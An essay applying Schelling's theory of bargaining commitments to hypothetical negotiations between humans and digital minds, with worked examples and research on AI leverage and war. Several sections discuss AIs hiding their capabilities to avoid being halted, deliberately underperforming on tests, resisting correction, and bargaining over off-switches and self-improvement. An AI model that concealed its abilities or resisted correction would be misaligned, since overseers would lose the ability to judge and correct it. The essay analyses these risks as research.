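# Irrevocable commitment as bargaining leverage in negotiations between humans and digital minds

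## How tying one's own hands can win a better bargain

Bargaining theory studies parties who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms. One of its older, counterintuitive findings is that a party can get better terms by giving up its power to accept worse ones. Suppose a union leader stirs up the members until they would throw out anyone who signed for a wage below $2. The leader can no longer settle for $1.60, and the employer, who knows this, has to pay $2 or sit through a strike. Economists call this a commitment, meaning a step that makes it impossible or very damaging for a party to concede later.

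The same tactic could one day be used in negotiations between humans and digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware and have interests or goals of their own. If such minds come to exist, they and humans may want the same energy, land or legal powers, and will have to settle who gets how much. Humans could enter those talks free to agree to anything, or they could bind themselves beforehand to a concession limit, a minimum share that they must keep.

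Whether a limit would help humans depends partly on digital minds, but much of the answer depends on how commitment works between any two parties. The economist Thomas Schelling did most of the early work on that subject. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) set out the idea, including the union example. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, that book led game theorists to study problems of timing and commitment that they had until then assumed away in their models.

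### Why a known range leaves the price open

A house sale in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates the basic terms. Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. The prices between those figures form the bargaining range, and both parties would prefer any of them to no sale. A party's disagreement payoff is what it ends up with if they fail to agree. Here, Aruna would keep a house she values at £50,000 and Mohan would keep his money. The surplus is what they gain together by agreeing. It is £20,000 at any price in the range, and the price determines only how they divide it. They reach an impasse if they part without a sale even though many prices would have suited them both.

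Even if each knows the other's limit, that doesn't settle the price. Mohan offers £55,000 and calls it final. Aruna knows that he would pay £65,000 rather than lose the house, so she has no reason to believe him. She asks for £65,000, but he knows that she would take £55,000. At every price in the range, one or the other would still give ground if necessary, and both know it. "There is no resting place," as Schelling put it. Whoever finally concedes does so only because they expect the other not to, and that expectation depends in turn on what they think the other expects of them.

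Later theory did identify some prices at which bargaining would settle. Haggling takes time, and Muthoo explains that the more patient party will get more of the surplus, while two equally impatient parties will probably split it, which here means a price of £60,000. A party less worried about the talks breaking down also does better. So Schelling's claim is strictly true only when no such factor favours a particular price. But even when one does, Mohan need not settle for £60,000 if he can find a way to make £52,000 truly his final offer.

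### The house and the $5,000 bet

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay no more than $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit won't help, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. Schelling observed that the truth is easier to prove than a falsehood, so the buyer should make his claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. But the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, so he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

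A bet works better, in which the buyer irrevocably and enforceably wagers with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Before the bet, he would have bought the house at $17,000 and come out $3,000 ahead. Now buying at that price would cost him $22,000 in all, $2,000 more than the house is worth to him, so he does better to walk away.

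| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | –$2,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | –$4,000 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 |

The stake has to exceed the $4,000 that the buyer would gain at $16,000. If he had staked only $3,000, he would still profit at any price below $17,000, so the seller could hold out for nearly that much.

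Schelling does not give the seller's minimum, but if it is $15,000, the bet lowers the highest possible price from $20,000 to $16,000. The seller can take $16,000 and gain $1,000, or keep the house and gain nothing. The buyer has secured four-fifths of the surplus without lying, and gave up only the freedom to pay more. Schelling described this with a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance", meaning the last moment at which somebody could still have prevented the crash. A commitment leaves that chance to the other side, so here only the seller can still save the sale.

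The tactic depends on three conditions that the example assumes. First, the bet must be irrevocable, or the seller will wait for the buyer to cancel it. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005), which explains that year's economics prize, makes the more general point that commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions. (The seller might also pay the third party to call off the bet, a weakness of most such contracts.) Second, the seller must know about the bet. A buyer who commits himself in secret gives up his flexibility and may lose the house. Third, the buyer must commit first, because a seller who has already bound himself to take no less than $19,000 cannot give way. If the two bargain by letter, each may commit before learning that the other has done so.

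Finally, the offer has to leave the seller better off than no sale. If her minimum had been $17,000 instead of $15,000, the bet would have wrecked a deal that both wanted. Even a seller who stands to gain might refuse out of spite, as Schelling allowed. Leverage is whatever makes the other side worse off without an agreement, such as its need for what one supplies. A commitment like the bet adds none, since it doesn't increase the seller's need for the buyer's money. It turns leverage that a party already has into a larger share of the gains. If a second buyer offered $18,000, the seller could ignore the bet.

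Few people bet on the price of a house, and Schelling's examples from life are messier. Besides the union leaders there are American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law, with no session due in time to change it, and national representatives who rouse public opinion at home until it permits no concession. He drew five features from these cases:

1. The tactic depends on convincing the other side that the commitment exists, as well as on making it.
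2. Commitments are hard to establish, and neither party can be sure how strong they are.
3. Both sides may be able to do something similar.
4. They are seldom able to do it equally well. A democratic government and a totalitarian one, for instance, may differ in how far public opinion can tie them.
5. Anyone who uses the tactic risks taking up an immovable position beyond what the other side can concede, and so ending in stalemate.

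The house buyer's bet has a stated penalty and a court to enforce it, but most real commitments lack both. A union leader who swore to get $2 might stay in office after signing for $1.80, and the employer has to guess how likely that is.

### Limits, threats, promises and bluffs

A bluff is a false claim about oneself or one's intentions, as when the buyer pretends that the house is worth only $16,000 to him. A bluff fails if the seller finds out the truth, while the bet works better the more the seller knows about it.

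A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can enforce it or release the person who made it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not hold it to its promise to repay. A buyer who bets that he won't exceed a maximum price, however, has to make the bet with someone other than the seller, because the seller would gladly release him from it.

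Threats are harder to distinguish from limits. In the 1960 book, Schelling explained that an ordinary commitment fixes what one will do, while a threat fixes how one will react to what the other does, and the threatener would prefer not to carry it out. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is only a warning, because one would want to call them anyway. In a small game Schelling used to show the difference, the first player picks one of two plans, and the second then goes along or refuses. Plan I gives the first player 2 and the second 1, while plan II gives the first player 1 and the second 2. If the second player refuses plan I, both get nothing. Without a commitment, the first player picks plan I, and the second goes along to get 1. But if the second player can bind herself to refuse plan I, the first will choose plan II, since 1 is better than nothing. An unconditional commitment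 to go along would have gained her nothing.

By that definition, a limit resembles a threat, because humans who bind themselves to turn down any share below it might regret the refusal when the time came. In practice, the two differ in how much worse off they can leave the other side. A refusal to trade leaves it with its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have had anyway, whereas burning down a house because its owner won't sell cheaply leaves her with less. The distinction is less clear when one party already controls what the other needs to survive. If a digital mind ran on machines that humans owned, failing to agree could mean losing its electricity, and a refusal to deal would then look much like a threat to switch it off.

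### What humans and digital minds might bargain over

"Bargaining" here means any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from a lawsuit to talks on the norms for settling space. DiGiovanni adopts this usage from Schelling in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, and suggests that advanced AIs might be capable of commitments that humans cannot make. Disputes with digital minds could concern money, energy or legal entitlements, including votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that digital beings with real moral standing would seem to deserve political representation, but that one vote per running copy would give most of the power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. Humans might set a limit here by reserving a fixed fraction of the votes.

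Other dealings would be much smaller. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AIs legal rights, including the right to sue over harm done to them (tort claims), would let humans and AIs make repeated small trades that benefit both. These trades need promises in Schelling's sense, meaning commitments the other side can enforce. A limit would specify what no trade could give away.

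Humans and digital minds have never held such a negotiation, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. It says present AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake, but only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are mistaken or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. Philosophers also dispute what the test should be. Most of the discussion has centred on sentience, the capacity to feel, but *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without it could in principle still be a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two "moral powers" in John Rawls's political philosophy.

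A limit can in principle move any counterpart that has goals, understands the limit and prefers some deal to none, whatever its moral status. But moral status matters a great deal to whether the limit is fair. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that "super-beneficiaries", minds with a capacity for welfare vastly greater than a human's, might have stronger moral claims to resources than humans do. Most of the experts did not expect such minds to account for much of total welfare within about ten years of the first digital mind. If such minds did come to exist, humans might find it hard to defend a share of resources that had seemed modest when they committed to it.

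### Ulysses and the rowers

People also bind themselves for reasons that have nothing to do with winning concessions from an opponent. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of the social theorist Jon Elster's second book on self-binding, lists what people protect themselves against: passion, changes in their preferences, and wanting to break their plans when the day arrives.

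Schelling's 1960 book mentions this use too, with examples of dieters who bet that they will keep to their diet and smokers who holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how, from the mid-1970s, Schelling applied the tactics of international conflict to people struggling with their own habits. The dieter's wager is the same device as the house buyer's bet, except that it works even if only the holder of the stake knows about it, whereas the buyer's bet is useless until the seller hears of it.

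A single commitment can both stop people from giving in and discourage others from pressing them. Schelling, who had threats in mind, mentions a Yale rule that barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. The rule would also stop a soft-hearted instructor from giving in, and students who know about it have little reason to plead. On a larger scale, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how a government can do better by handing monetary policy to an independent banker, even if elected politicians would always act in the public interest of the moment, because firms and unions set prices and wages according to the policy they expect. A limit that humans set on themselves might likewise stop later negotiators from giving in when tired or signing away their successors' share for an immediate benefit, and show digital minds that there was little to gain by pressing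 them.

The preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) gives a less flattering view of such rules. Elster reports that he changed his mind about constitutions after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. He finds the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A limit set on humanity's behalf would mostly bind humans who had no part in setting it, and who may understand digital minds far better than those who did. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates can know which Ulysses to trust. Officials in charge of a human limit would have to answer that question whenever a later government asked them to lift it.

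## Working out what humans could gain and lose

A side that sets a concession limit can only claim surplus that exists, so it has to start from what each side would get without a deal. Suppose humans and digital minds have 100 units of energy to divide. If they fail to agree, humans get 20 units, digital minds get 40, and the other 40 are wasted on sabotage, fighting or abandoned projects. The wasted 40 units are the surplus that a deal would save. Splitting the surplus evenly adds 20 to each side's disagreement payoff, which gives humans 40 and digital minds 60.

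Now suppose that humans have already bound themselves to accept no less than 60, and that digital minds know it. They can take the other 40, or refuse and get 40 anyway. If they take it, the limit has earned humans 20 units more than the even split would have. (Digital minds with nothing to lose might well refuse, so in practice humans would have to leave them slightly more than 40. The round numbers ignore this.)

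The highest limit that digital minds would accept is always 100 minus their own disagreement payoff. The humans' payoff of 20 has no effect on that ceiling, though it determines how much an impasse would hurt them. If digital minds had a better alternative to a deal, the ceiling would drop quickly:

| Digital minds get without a deal | Surplus | Even split (humans / digital minds) | Highest limit digital minds would accept |
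|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 / 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 10 | 25 / 75 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 / 80 | 20, which humans would have anyway |

If digital minds could get 70 without a deal, they would refuse humans who insisted on 60, and the humans would end up with 20 instead of the 25 they could have got through ordinary bargaining. If digital minds could get 80 without a deal, no commitment would gain humans anything. So the case for a limit depends heavily on how well digital minds could manage without humans.

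### What AI could produce without human help

The most detailed attempt to work out what humans could gain and lose is *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026). Mohseni asks when an AI that doesn't care about humans would still leave them as well off as they were before AI existed. The argument applies to any AI that acts as if it pursued goals, whatever its inner life.

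In Mohseni's model, humans get a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest, which it turns into whatever it wants. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive enough to keep supplying labour, chips and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity drops to a fraction θ (theta) of the full rate. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. At θ = 0 the AI can produce nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

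If the AI took all the resources and lost human help, it would produce a fraction θ of its maximum. If it gave humans the share *x* and kept their help, it would produce 1 − *x* of the maximum. So it prefers the deal only when *x* is less than 1 − θ. An AI with an independence of θ = 0.4 would give up to 60% of resources to humans, which is one way to get the figures of 40 and 60 in the example.

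Humans may also be able to make a breakdown in negotiations worse for the AI, for instance by cutting power lines or destroying data centres. Mohseni writes this loss as γ (gamma), a fraction of the AI's maximum output. It lowers the AI's disagreement payoff to θ − γ, so the largest share the AI would give up rises to 1 − θ + γ.

The last ingredient is *x*ₕ, the share that would leave humans exactly as well off as before AI. They once had everything, but AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so they can match their old standard of living with less. With the formula Mohseni uses in his calculations, humans need a third of resources if AI has tripled that productivity, and a tenth if it has raised it tenfold. An AI without any care for humans will leave them better off than before only if

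*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ

In words, the AI's need for humans and the damage humans could do to it must together outweigh what humans require. The share must also be large enough to keep human suppliers working. If humans need a third, they pass this test in the first row of the table, where the AI would give up 60%. They fail it in the second row, where with a limit of 30 they would get everything that digital minds were willing to concede and still be slightly worse off than before AI.

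The AI's raw capability does not appear directly in the condition. An AI that became a thousand times more productive, but needed humans just as much, would gain a thousand times more from their help and give up the same share for it. Capability affects the condition through γ, because a fixed amount of damage matters less to a richer opponent. If humans could destroy 20 units of output, an AI that could make 100 units would lose a fifth of its output, but one that could make 1,000 would lose only a fiftieth.

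Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it, that more capable AI will depend less on humans, as it learns to do all human work and robots take over the supply chain for computing. But he allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the AI's dependence need not end.

### Where a limit could make a difference

The condition identifies deals that the AI would accept, but humans may not get any of them. Mohseni represents patience, speed and skill at commitment with a single number, the AI's bargaining power. As this number approaches its maximum, the AI gives humans only enough to keep them working, or what they would have had without a deal, whichever is more.

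On Mohseni's illustrative path of AI progress, humans fall below their pre-AI standard when the AI's independence reaches about 0.34. Until it reaches 0.67, however, some deals that the AI would accept would still keep humans above that standard. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values for the model. Such a deal existed in 62.3% of them, but bargaining with an AI that did not care about humans produced one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities of real-world outcomes.

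Mohseni does not consider a human concession limit, but one could help humans in this gap. They have enough leverage to get a good deal but miss it because they bargain from a weak position, which is the problem Schelling's tactic addresses. Once the AI is independent enough to leave the gap, humans can stay above their old standard only if the AI cares about them. If its goals are also insatiable, meaning it can always use more resources, the care required approaches perfect alignment with human interests as the AI becomes more capable.

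Treating humans as one party leaves out competition and inequality among them. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A country that bound itself to insist on 60 units might lose the whole deal to a neighbour that had not. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere has leverage. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. Even without any care from the AI, this group stays above its pre-AI standard until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs a highly caring AI to stay above theirs when independence is 0.5. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Even so, a deal that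 gives humans 60 units could divide those units very unequally.

### A promise that the stronger side will not keep

These figures describe a single moment, and the balance between humans and AI will probably change. Suppose the two sides have agreed on 40 units for humans and 60 for digital minds, and that humans can still halt AI progress, which would freeze those terms. If they let progress continue, there will be 150 units to divide instead of 100. But by then digital minds will be able to get 130 without a deal, and humans only 10. Splitting the remaining 10 evenly will leave humans with 15.

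Humans who foresee this will halt and keep their 40. Both sides would prefer to continue and divide the 150 units, with 50 for humans and 100 for digital minds. Digital minds would gladly promise that split today, but humans know that once digital minds can get 130 by themselves, they will have no reason to settle for 100.

Mohseni derives the same result in general form, showing that humans may halt even when this leaves both sides worse off, and that a credible promise from the AI would prevent it. In a numerical example, he varied how much independence and bargaining power the AI would later have. Wasteful halts occurred in 65% of cases when the AI did not care about humans at all. They rose to 86% when its care for humans was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because an AI that cares somewhat gives humans better terms at the start, so they have more to lose. The halts disappeared only when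 its care was above about 0.995.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they first studied it as a cause of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect the other to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war. Fearon considers such a promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that the commitment problem alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

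In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be to ruin a deal. To buy off a rival that is strong today, the rising side can hand over everything available now, plus whatever it can credibly promise for later, but it can't credibly promise so much that it would later do better by fighting. Bargaining therefore breaks down when the rising side's guaranteed payoff grows by more than the whole surplus from one period to the next. A sudden shift may therefore rule out a settlement that a slower one would allow.

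### What humans could gain by binding early

Fixing a limit now, while humans are strong, would not by itself preserve their leverage. Suppose humans committed today to accepting no less than 45 of the later 150 units. Digital minds would later refuse that demand, because the 105 units left for them would be less than the 130 they could get alone.

Fearon mentions a commitment that could work better. If the declining side could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to greater demands, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now. In the example, the fight would have to reduce digital minds' 130 units by at least 25, to 105 or less. Such a commitment is a threat in Schelling's sense, which goes beyond refusing to deal, and humans would also lose heavily if they had to carry it out.

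Humans may make better use of an early start by binding AI. Mohseni recommends building devices that commit AI to future terms, and doing so while humans can still halt its progress, because the terms of any later device would reflect the AI's greater strength. He also recommends preserving humans' ability to impose losses on AI. Both would be difficult, and a commitment device would have to hold a party that might one day outthink its enforcers.

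Digital minds that are gaining power would have a motive to sign early. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that a rising party in Fearon's and Powell's models wants peace now so that its power can keep growing. But they also name Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway.

### Why each side might misjudge the other

The example assumes that both disagreement payoffs are known. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, thinks that humans and AIs would be unusually bad at estimating them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), he considers AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is that much more powerful.

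Goldstein uses the standard bargaining model of war, which treats war as a lottery that destroys part of what is at stake and gives all the rest to one side. The running example fits this model if a war would destroy 40 of the 100 units and humans had a one-in-three chance of winning the other 60. On average, humans would get 20 and digital minds 40. The surplus is the amount the war would destroy, so whenever a war would destroy anything, there are deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

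That holds only if they agree about the odds. Suppose digital minds correctly put their own chance of winning at two in three, while humans are certain that they themselves would win. Humans then expect 60 units from a war and digital minds expect 40, which adds up to 100, so no surplus seems to be left. The humans' error has to be this large because the war in the example is so destructive. If a war would destroy only 10 units, a smaller error would be enough. If each side thought it had a 60% chance of winning, each would expect 54 units, and no division of 100 could satisfy both.

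Goldstein thinks that humans could make even the wild error. People who assume that AIs will always be docile tools in effect put their own chance of victory at 100%. Those who take the matter seriously would still have little to go on:

- A score on a multiple-choice benchmark does not convert into odds of winning a conflict.
- Humans and AIs have never fought, and familiar weapons may not carry over. A pathogen does nothing to software.
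- Developers can't read an AI's strategies off its code, since these emerge from training.
- AIs may analyse evidence so differently that the same facts lead them to another estimate.

Goldstein's argument draws on theory, wars between human states, and what researchers know about current AI systems. Nobody has data on how humans and AIs would judge each other in a real dispute.

Fearon argues that two sides who would both gain by avoiding a war may still not share what they know, because each also gains by misleading the other. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed an unsupported claim of Japanese strength, and a convincing explanation would have revealed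 the plan of attack.

Capable AIs might instead have an incentive to look weak. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and the drawbacks of hiding are small enough, every highly capable AI does better by concealing its ability. This applies to well-meaning AIs too, so finding that an AI had hidden its ability would not prove that it was misaligned. Researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

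For anyone setting a limit, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate what digital minds would get without a deal. If humans thought that figure was 40 when it was really 70, they might limit their offer to 60 and end up with an impasse. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since that rule makes hiding capabilities worthwhile. Goldstein suggests war games and better tests of the abilities that would matter in a conflict. Humans will still have to set any limit without knowing exactly what digital minds would get without a deal, and this uncertainty affects how high the limit should be.

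### Bargains over power itself

Goldstein's other main worry is that the two sides could not trust each other to keep a bargain, for the reasons Fearon and Powell give. AI capabilities may also rise in jumps, particularly if AIs speed up their own improvement, and Powell's condition suggests that jumps are the most dangerous kind of shift.

Some disputes would make this worse because they concern power directly. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a right for AIs to improve themselves. If humans gave up the off-switch, they would have less leverage in every later negotiation, so they would lose far more than it seemed at the time. Fearon gives the precedent of Finland in 1939, when the Soviet Union asked for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him to stop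 there, and the two countries went to war.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would allow a limited shift in power. This may be too pessimistic. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that rational states never fight over things that shift power, so long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Bargaining can fail when one more concession changes the balance abruptly, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. By that reasoning, a computing budget that rises in small steps should be easier to negotiate than an off-switch that either works or doesn't. But the weaker side in Fearon's model avoids war by conceding a little more each time, so humans could lose a great deal without ever reaching a point where resistance was worthwhile. A limit meant to prevent this would have to cover the sources of leverage as well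 as shares of energy or money.

### Could humans do well without leverage?

Several writers think that humans will prosper alongside advanced AI even without much bargaining strength. If they are right, a limit matters less.

Some appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because its time is scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on this basis that most people could keep well-paid jobs, since the supply of AI is limited. He makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing, since starving humans to make more AI might be advantageous there. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, similarly expects AIs with their own goals to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade for property within existing institutions, reasoning that the world is not zero-sum.

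Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that human help is worth something to the AI, but it has to be worth more than the share of resources humans need. If an AI could produce 90% as much without humans, it would pay no more than a tenth of resources for their help. Humans would then stay above their old standard of living only if AI had made resources more than ten times as productive in human hands. This could happen, so the objection can't be dismissed, but trade becomes less able to support humans as the AI's output without them approaches its output with them. Competition between AIs for human workers would push wages up towards the most an AI would pay, but wouldn't raise that maximum.

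Perhaps humans will need few resources. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes legal freedoms that would let AIs pursue their goals openly, and Mohseni credits Barnett with the point that an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm humans who only want a comfortable life. Mohseni accepts this for humans who care only about consumption. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it must care about them to some degree, because correction threatens its goals however rich everyone is. And an AI that has unlimited goals and neither needs nor fears humans loses something with every unit of resources it leaves them, even if they need few. Low needs would let humans set a modest limit, which digital minds are more likely to accept, though they would still refuse it if there were no surplus to compensate them.

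AIs might also leave humans alone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from examples in nature that powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. If so, humans in the running example would get much more than 20 without a deal. If they got 60, there would be no surplus, and they would not need a limit because they would already have everything it could win them.

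Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if the AI wants nothing they have. But an AI could ruin them without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. He is also less optimistic about the evidence from nature. He thinks very unequal partnerships last when the stronger partner still needs the weaker or controls its reproduction. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

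The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live on income from their property if all parties accepted the same legal system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that because current law gives AIs no rights, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disable the other permanently, whatever the other does. They propose escaping this dilemma by giving AIs legal rights that would allow the two sides to trade repeatedly.

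Mohseni doubts that such rights can replace leverage. They keep the peace only while an AI gains more from future trade than from breaking the rules, and its gains from trade with humans fall towards zero as it stops needing them. Courts and police could still deter it by punishing breaches, which his model counts as part of γ, the losses that humans can impose. But those losses have to keep pace with what the AI can produce. If the law still held after humans had lost their leverage, either another AI would be enforcing it, whose goals would then matter too, or the constraint would be internal to the first AI, which Mohseni regards as a form of alignment.

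## Deciding where to set the limit

In the running example, humans who know that digital minds would get 40 units without a deal can bind themselves to accept no less than 60, and gain 20 units over an even split. In practice, humans are unlikely to know the digital minds' no-deal payoff exactly. Suppose it could be anything from 20 to 60, with every value equally likely, and humans must fix their limit before they find out. The average is still 40, but a limit of 60 now fails half the time, because digital minds could get more than 40 without a deal.

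A limit of *s* leaves digital minds 100 − *s*, and they accept only if they could not do better without a deal. For limits between 40 and 80, the chance of that is (80 − *s*)/40. Humans get *s* if digital minds accept and 20 if they refuse, so their average payoff is

20 + (*s* − 20) × (80 − *s*)/40

A higher limit makes a deal more valuable to humans but less likely. The best balance is a limit of 50, halfway between 20 and 80.

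| Limit | Chance of a deal | Humans' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 45 | 87.5% | 41.9 |
| 50 | 75% | 42.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 40 |
| 70 | 25% | 32.5 |

Even the best limit ends in an impasse a quarter of the time. If humans made no commitment and split the surplus evenly once the facts were known, they would get 40 on average. Committing now gains them 2.5 units instead of 20, and digital minds lose 8.75, because the failed deals waste energy that the two sides could have shared.

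Better information would help a lot. If humans could narrow the range to between 30 and 50, digital minds would always accept a limit of 50, and the gain from committing would be 10. The war games and capability tests that Goldstein recommends could therefore be worthwhile. *Preemption or Wait and See?* gives a similar result for a model in which either of two parties may commit before learning the size of the surplus. In that model, the uncertainty must be small enough for committing early to be the better choice whatever the other party does.

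The table treats the limit as a final offer, so humans get exactly *s* or no deal. But a limit is only a minimum, and humans might bargain for more when digital minds turn out to have a poor alternative. Suppose the two sides still split the surplus evenly whenever that gives humans more than their limit. Half the time, a limit of 40 raises the humans' share to 40, and the other half they get an even split averaging 45. Their overall average is 42.5, as much as the best final offer gives, with no risk of impasse. Any limit from 40 to 50 gives the same average, so going above 40 only adds risk. This works only if humans can find out during the talks how weak the other side's alternative is. If digital minds could hide it and concede no more than the limit, humans would get 40 every time.

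### When a small share is nearly enough

So far, every unit has counted equally for humans. But most people care far more about the units that keep them fed, housed and safe than about the ones that come after. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take this to an extreme. They imagine sharing the world with super-beneficiaries, with their vast capacity for welfare, and compare three policies:

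- Humans get 100% of resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the last policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also give ordinary humans more than 90% of what they could want, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's entire economy.

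If they are right, and if an impasse would leave humans with nothing, humans have little reason to hold out for more. Suppose having everything is worth 1 to humans. A limit of 0.01% is then worth at least 0.9 if digital minds are sure to accept it. No higher limit can be worth more than 1, so none justifies adding more than 10 percentage points to the risk of impasse, and most justify much less. Suppose, for example, that each tenfold increase in the human share is worth 0.025. Raising the limit from 0.01% to 0.1% would then be a mistake if it added more than about 2.7 percentage points to the risk.

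Where to set the limit depends largely on what humans would have if no deal were reached. If they could securely keep a fifth of a world as rich as it would be with a deal, they would already have most of what they wanted and would risk little by holding out. But if digital minds create most of the wealth, failing to reach a deal might leave humans with a fifth of a much poorer world, or with a share they could not defend.

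Some human goals don't level off like this. People who want distant galaxies left untouched, or filled with as many happy humans as possible, lose something with every galaxy they give up. Status and political control also depend on relative shares. Shulman and Bostrom offer the 90% figure only as a possibility, and they think it is harder to stop either party from later violating the other's interests than to describe a division that suits both. A share of 0.01% is worth little if digital minds can take it back. Humans might therefore claim a small share of resources and bargain harder for whatever protects it, such as votes or control of key infrastructure.

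### What people claim when they can bind themselves

The energy example also assumes that digital minds accept any deal that beats an impasse, but people often reject such deals. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money and the responder accepts or rejects it. A purely self-interested responder would take any positive amount, but real responders are very likely to reject a fifth of the money or less.

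In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested what happens when players can bind themselves before bargaining. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play 16 rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, a pair divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing, so the surplus was 10 euros. A third of the students played the ordinary ultimatum game. In a second group of the same size, the responder could first announce a minimum, and the software blocked any deal that gave the responder less. In the remaining group, both players could make such commitments at the same time.

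In the ordinary game, self-interested players would leave the whole surplus to the proposer. But a responder who could commit should claim 10 euros and leave the proposer 2. Chlaß and Miettinen argue that the same should happen when both can commit, because a proposer does at least as well by waiting to see the responder's claim.

No responder claimed 10 euros. Their commitments averaged an estimated 6.4 euros, and the most common was exactly half. Students were bolder as proposers in the ordinary game, where they had the same advantage. Seven of them demanded at least 10 euros for themselves, 39 times in all. When both players could commit, proposers committed too, and by the end almost everyone on both sides claimed 5 or 6 euros.

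Responders still earned more when they could commit. By the last rounds, they made about 5.9 euros, compared with 3.6 in the ordinary game, while proposers earned about the same in both games. Most of the responders' gain therefore came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Almost all late rounds ended in agreement when players could commit, whereas responders in the ordinary game kept rejecting offers. (Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders out-earned proposers when only responders could commit, but their estimates show no significant difference.) A public limit may help both sides if it spares them from guessing what the other will accept. The energy example lacks this benefit because ordinary bargaining never fails there. But the students needed practice to reach these results, and humans may have only one chance to set a limit for digital minds.

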